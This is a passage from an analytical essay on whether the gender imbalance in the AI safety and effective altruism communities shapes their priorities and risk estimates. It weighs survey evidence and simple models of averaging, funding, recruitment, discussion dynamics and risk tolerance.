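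Lazar and Nelson noted that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. A company could do both without one causing the other, for example if it were cutting costs while hiring for its newest models. Showing a trade-off would require budgets in which money moved from those teams to safety. In academic research, at least, the number of ethics papers kept growing, though the number of safety papers grew faster.

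Public attention is scarcer than research funding, since congressional hearings have limited time. Kasirzadeh argues in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that letting one extreme scenario dominate the discussion sidelines the engineers fixing today's brittle systems and makes practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction. I find this the most persuasive form of the complaint, though it isn't about gender.

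### Replies to the argument

A man might start worrying about extinction for a poor reason and still be right. Bias matters more for expert estimates than for arguments, because anyone can check an argument step by step, but people have to take an expert's estimate of the chance of extinction partly on trust.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and a group then raises the alarm. If the group would raise it 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not, your estimate should rise to about 31%. If it would raise the alarm 80% of the time either way, your estimate should stay at 10%. Similarly, showing that affluent men would fear superintelligence whether or not it is dangerous would mean that their fear is not evidence of danger, but it would not make the danger any less likely than it seemed before they spoke.

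Each side has also questioned the other's motives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about extinction from AI, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that most people in the field of AI bias had been "very scornful of extinction risk". He guessed that they wanted to broaden the term "AI safety" to end efforts to prevent extinction. He offered no more evidence for this than Crawford did for the claim about the motives of affluent white men.

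Women also hold these concerns. Holly Elmore founded the American branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, and spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A few prominent women are weak evidence, though, because people who join a movement already agree with it. The women in the survey of NLP researchers are a better test, since they had not joined the safety community. They were somewhat more likely than their male colleagues to think an AI catastrophe plausible, the opposite of what one would expect if the fear were particular to men.

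Torres's change of mind illustrates how hard it is to separate identity from argument. Torres gave three reasons for leaving longtermism: they had begun to read scholars who were not white men, they had come to think the philosophical arguments were weaker than they had hoped, and they had read about utopian movements that turned violent. Only the first reason concerns the scholars' identity, but it may have led to the other two.

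### Averaging members' views

The simplest way for the sex ratio to matter is through the average of members' views. The effect of moving to equal numbers is:

change in the average = (0.5 − women's share) × (women's average − men's average)

Women made up 27.7% of the men and women who responded to the 2024 EA Survey. With equal numbers of each, the average view of a risk would shift by 22% of the gap between men's and women's average views. In a group with nine men for every woman, moving to equal numbers would shift the average by 40% of that gap.

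With these fractions, most plausible effects are small. Even if men and women in the EA Survey had differed over longtermist causes as much as highly engaged and less engaged members did (9.2 percentage points), equal numbers of men and women would have lowered those causes' share of resources by only 2 points, from about 35% to 33%.

For technical alignment research, the closest comparison is the gap of about 0.3 standard deviations between men and women among NLP researchers. Equal numbers of men and women would move the average by 0.12 standard deviations, about a twelfth of the distance between safety researchers and academics on whether people exaggerate catastrophic risks. This shift in the average might change the field's estimates slightly, but it could not turn a sceptical field into an alarmed one, or the reverse.

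The formula assumes that the women who joined would think like the women already there, and that nobody's views would change in a more balanced group. The size of the gap among members also depends on how people decide whether to join.

Suppose concern about AI follows a bell curve among both men and women, and women's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher, about the gap in Pew's question on whether AI will harm society. Suppose also that everyone whose concern is at least 2 standard deviations above the men's average joins the field, and nobody else does.

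- About 2.3% of men and 3.6% of women would join, so 61% of the members would be women.
- The male members' concern would average 2.37 standard deviations above the average man's, and the female members' 2.40.
- The gap between them would therefore be about 0.02, a tenth of the gap in the public.

The gender gap in risk perception nearly disappears within the field because everyone in it is above the same high threshold of concern about AI, and most are only just above it. Equal numbers of men and women would then make no noticeable difference to the average level of concern.

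Concern alone therefore cannot explain why the community is mostly male. For the field to have nine men per woman, a very concerned man must be about 14 times as likely to join as an equally concerned woman because of other factors, such as technical training and recruitment through rationalist forums.

But a sharp cut-off is an extreme assumption. If each extra standard deviation of concern instead multiplied a person's chance of joining by the same factor, women would still be in the majority, but the gap in concern among members would remain 0.2 standard deviations. Real decisions to join probably lie between these two cases. If so, going from nine men per woman to parity would change members' average concern by between 0.01 and 0.08 standard deviations.

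### Founders and funders

A community's priorities depend far more on who controls its money than on what most of its members, male or female, think. If one funder provides 80% of the money and spends none of it on existing harms, while everyone else spends 20% of theirs on such harms, the community as a whole spends 4% of its money on them.

For years, AI safety relied on one large donor. In 2022 it also received a great deal of money from the Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, those grants strengthened the effective altruist and longtermist communities and increased their influence on how outsiders think about AI, before FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

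AE Studio found signs that funders' priorities differed from those of community members. It asked effective altruists how promising they considered AI risk and how they thought the community would answer. On what appears to be a five-point scale, their own answers averaged 3.84 and their predictions averaged 4.43. The causes that received the most money matched the predictions better than members' own views. AE Studio's explanation was that major funders such as Open Philanthropy cared more about extinction than the wider community did, and that members mistook the funders' priorities for everyone's.

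This makes founders and funders a more plausible source of bias than averaging, but it does not show that their gender was the cause. Open Philanthropy's main donors, for example, are a married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

The field's isolation from universities may have mattered more. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Gebru, a critic of the field, remembers many people in AI laughing at Elon Musk's warnings during the same period. A few founders could set the agenda because almost everyone else, women included, stayed away.

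Founders also influence what a field's name covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries affect which researchers count as experts and who takes part in public and political conversations. Yudkowsky wants different names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly, because he thinks different problems need different thinking. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that safety had always been a broad term and that the British government had tried to narrow it. On the weekend Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, she said, the American vice president gave a speech that included consumer fraud, young people's mental health and the surveillance of workers.

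The vice president was Kamala Harris and the British prime minister was Rishi Sunak, but they also came from different parties and countries, so comparing them cannot show that gender made the difference. Officials could still choose a broad definition while the research field remained mostly male.

### Who feels welcome to join

The sex ratio could also sustain itself. If women see few other women in a field, some will go elsewhere, and the field will lose the work they would have done.

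Athena, a programme for women in alignment research, set out to change this. *Announcing Athena* drew an analogy with parliaments, where women in sufficient numbers promote legislation on women's and children's rights and speak up more for local communities. This analogy about which topics get raised only partly fits a research field, because voters elect politicians to raise new subjects, while junior researchers usually work on what a supervisor or funder has chosen.

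One commenter on the announcement called the studies behind the programme's reasoning dubious and suggested it would be enough to say that some women prefer programmes for women. Another made the simpler argument that "we need everyone we can get". That is a reason to recruit women even if they see the risks just as the field's current members do, since AI safety loses talent when people who could contribute stay away because of their gender.

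The evidence on why women stay away from effective altruism comes mostly from women who got involved. *Bridging EA's Gender Gap* describes a workshop at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam, where about 60 people, some 40 of them women, discussed in groups of five why so few women join and what might attract more. The participants had all chosen to attend the conference, so the workshop missed the women who stay away, whose reasons matter most. *On sexism in the effective altruism community*, by a woman involved since 2019, describes the movement as having its own kind of sexism, which she had to learn to defend herself against. She considered it neither particularly sexist nor particularly free of sexism.

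The barrier's effect on the field's view of risk depends on which women it keeps out. If it discourages women regardless of how worried they are, those who remain will be about as worried as the men, as in the calculation with a shared cut-off. If it keeps out all but the most worried women, those who remain will be much more worried than the men. For example, if men in that calculation joined at 2 standard deviations and women only at 3, there would be about nine men per woman, and the gap in concern among members would be about 0.9 standard deviations, more than four times the gap among the public.

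A difference that large would probably show up even in small surveys. AE Studio surveyed a dozen women, just enough to detect it, but the gender differences the company highlighted were about methods and disciplines. The EA Survey also found no clear gender gap on AI risks. A barrier that only the most alarmed women overcome therefore seems unlikely, though neither survey asked directly about fear of extinction. If such a barrier did exist, removing it would make the field slightly less alarmed on average, because the women who then joined would be less worried than the few already in it.

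Women's share of MATS applicants, counting only men and women, rose from 25% in cohort 7.0 to 32% in cohort 10.0. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to want to work on governance, this change would raise the share of all applicants who wanted to do so by only 1.4 points.

### What gets said in discussion

A small minority can affect a conversation more than its share of the group would imply, because only one person needs to raise a topic. If, for example, each woman at a meeting has a 30% chance of raising a subject and each man has a 2% chance, there is a 42% chance that someone mentions it in a group of nine men and one woman, and an 85% chance in a group of five men and five women. If the only woman in the first group decides that speaking up is not worth the trouble, the chance drops to 17%. For subjects that rarely occur to men, the sex ratio could therefore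 make a large difference that the averaging formula would not capture.

Some women have decided that speaking out was not worth the trouble. In *What happened to the Women and Effective Altruism post*, a woman explained why she had taken down an article about women's experiences in the movement a day or two after posting it on the EA Forum. She had hoped to prompt action but found the responses mob-like. She wrote that some treated the problem as normal, some dismissed it and others attacked her. She also felt unsafe because she had posted under her own name.

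The article concerned the treatment of women, not AI risk, and the episode is one person's account. But someone who has seen such a reaction may hesitate to tell the same forum that it neglects sexual deepfakes. No one has counted how often this happens, or how often men withdraw posts for similar reasons.

AE Studio's survey provides broader evidence that people in these communities misjudge their colleagues' views. Only about a quarter of effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but members predicted that more than 40% would. People who wrongly believe they are in a minority tend to keep quiet, which makes the mistake harder to correct. This could hide the views of women who favour other causes, but it could equally hide those of men. Men make up most of the sceptics in any sample with two men per woman and only small gender differences.

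### Did men's tolerance for risk favour building advanced AI?

Some companies that take catastrophic risks seriously develop the technology they fear, on the theory that careful people should build it first. Gebru describes a cycle in which worried people founded OpenAI, and other worried people later left it to found Anthropic. Torres thinks the danger comes from combining a utopian goal with a willingness to add up harms and benefits, since almost any means can seem justified if the end is utopia.

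Gender could affect how risks are weighed through differences in risk aversion. Men chose the gamble more often than women did in a lottery question asked by Borwein and colleagues. A field run mostly by men might therefore accept a gamble on advanced AI that a balanced field would refuse.

Whether building AI is a gamble of this kind depends on what happens if careful people stay out. Suppose other companies would build it anyway, with a 12% chance of catastrophe, and a careful company could reduce that to 10% by joining. Then even the most cautious person should want it to join. But if its arrival speeds up the race and raises the chance to 15%, a cautious person should want it to stay out, while someone who cares more about the benefits might still favour joining. Risk tolerance affects the choice only in the second case. Much of the argument about these companies is a factual dispute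 over which case is real.

AE Studio's 2024 survey is evidence against the idea that the field attracts risk-takers. On the General Risk Propensity Scale, a questionnaire on how willing people are to take risks, fewer than 15% of the alignment researchers and fewer than 15% of the effective altruists showed a strong taste for risk. AE Studio described both groups' attitudes to risk-taking as fairly tepid, especially the alignment researchers'. The alignment researchers generally did not think that alignment research was on track to succeed before AGI arrived, and most supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown in AI development, which would be unlikely if this mostly male group were eager to take risks with AI.

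When AE Studio used respondents' personality and moral traits to predict their support for a pause, the best predictor was how much they valued liberty. People's views on a pause may therefore have as much to do with freedom from interference as with danger. This evidence is weak because the sample had 125 people and AE Studio tested many such predictions.

A more serious limitation for this question is that the survey sampled alignment researchers, most of whom are not the founders, executives and investors who decide whether to build advanced AI. AE Studio did find that the leaders of alignment organisations, about 18% of the alignment sample or some 22 people, were unusually optimistic by temperament, meaning that they expected good things in life generally. Optimists could find a gamble more attractive without having any taste for risk, because they expect to win.

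Differences over benefits may matter more than differences over risk. A speaker at an event described by Stanford's Clayman Institute for Gender Research argued that people who code, most of whom are men, overestimate how useful AI is outside coding. Among the experts in Pew's survey, men were much more likely than women to expect AI to be good for the country. If the men who lead AI companies share this optimism, they could accept more danger than women would, even if everyone had the same attitude to risk. Pew did not ask what chance of catastrophe respondents would accept in return for those benefits.

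Willingness to take risks can also draw people towards preventing a catastrophe. In the EA Survey, respondents who endorsed being roughly risk-neutral, even if it made them more likely to have no impact at all, gave AI risks a higher priority and global health a lower one. Research on extinction is such a gamble, since most of it may achieve nothing. If men in effective altruism tolerate more risk than women do, that might have led the movement to spend more on preventing catastrophe. But the survey's published results show no clear gender gap on AI risks, which suggests that any such effect is small.

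### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Each channel predicts something that researchers could look for.

| Channel | What one would expect to find | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Women and men in the field give different estimates of the same risk | Ask several hundred members of each gender, anonymously, for the chance of extinction by a given year |
| Founders and funders | Spending follows the priorities of a few people even where members disagree | Compare grants that panels with more and fewer women awarded from similar pools of applications |
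| Joining | People who considered the field and stayed away had different priorities from those who joined | Survey everyone who finished an introductory course, including those who never applied for a job |
| Discussion | Women's private priorities differ from what they say in public | Compare anonymous answers with the same people's posts and comments |

A survey of risk tolerance should ask AI company staff and independent researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is if the company builds advanced AI, and the highest chance of catastrophe at which they would still approve. Two people who both expect a 10% chance may disagree about whether to approve if one would accept 20% and the other only 1%. If men and women gave similar answers to the first question but different answers to the second, the sex ratio could have affected the field's decisions without affecting its forecasts.

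The test of founders and funders could start with existing records. MATS mentors chose their own fellows until 2026, so MATS could compare projects under mentors of different genders within the same research area. It would need to combine several cohorts to include more than a handful of female mentors.
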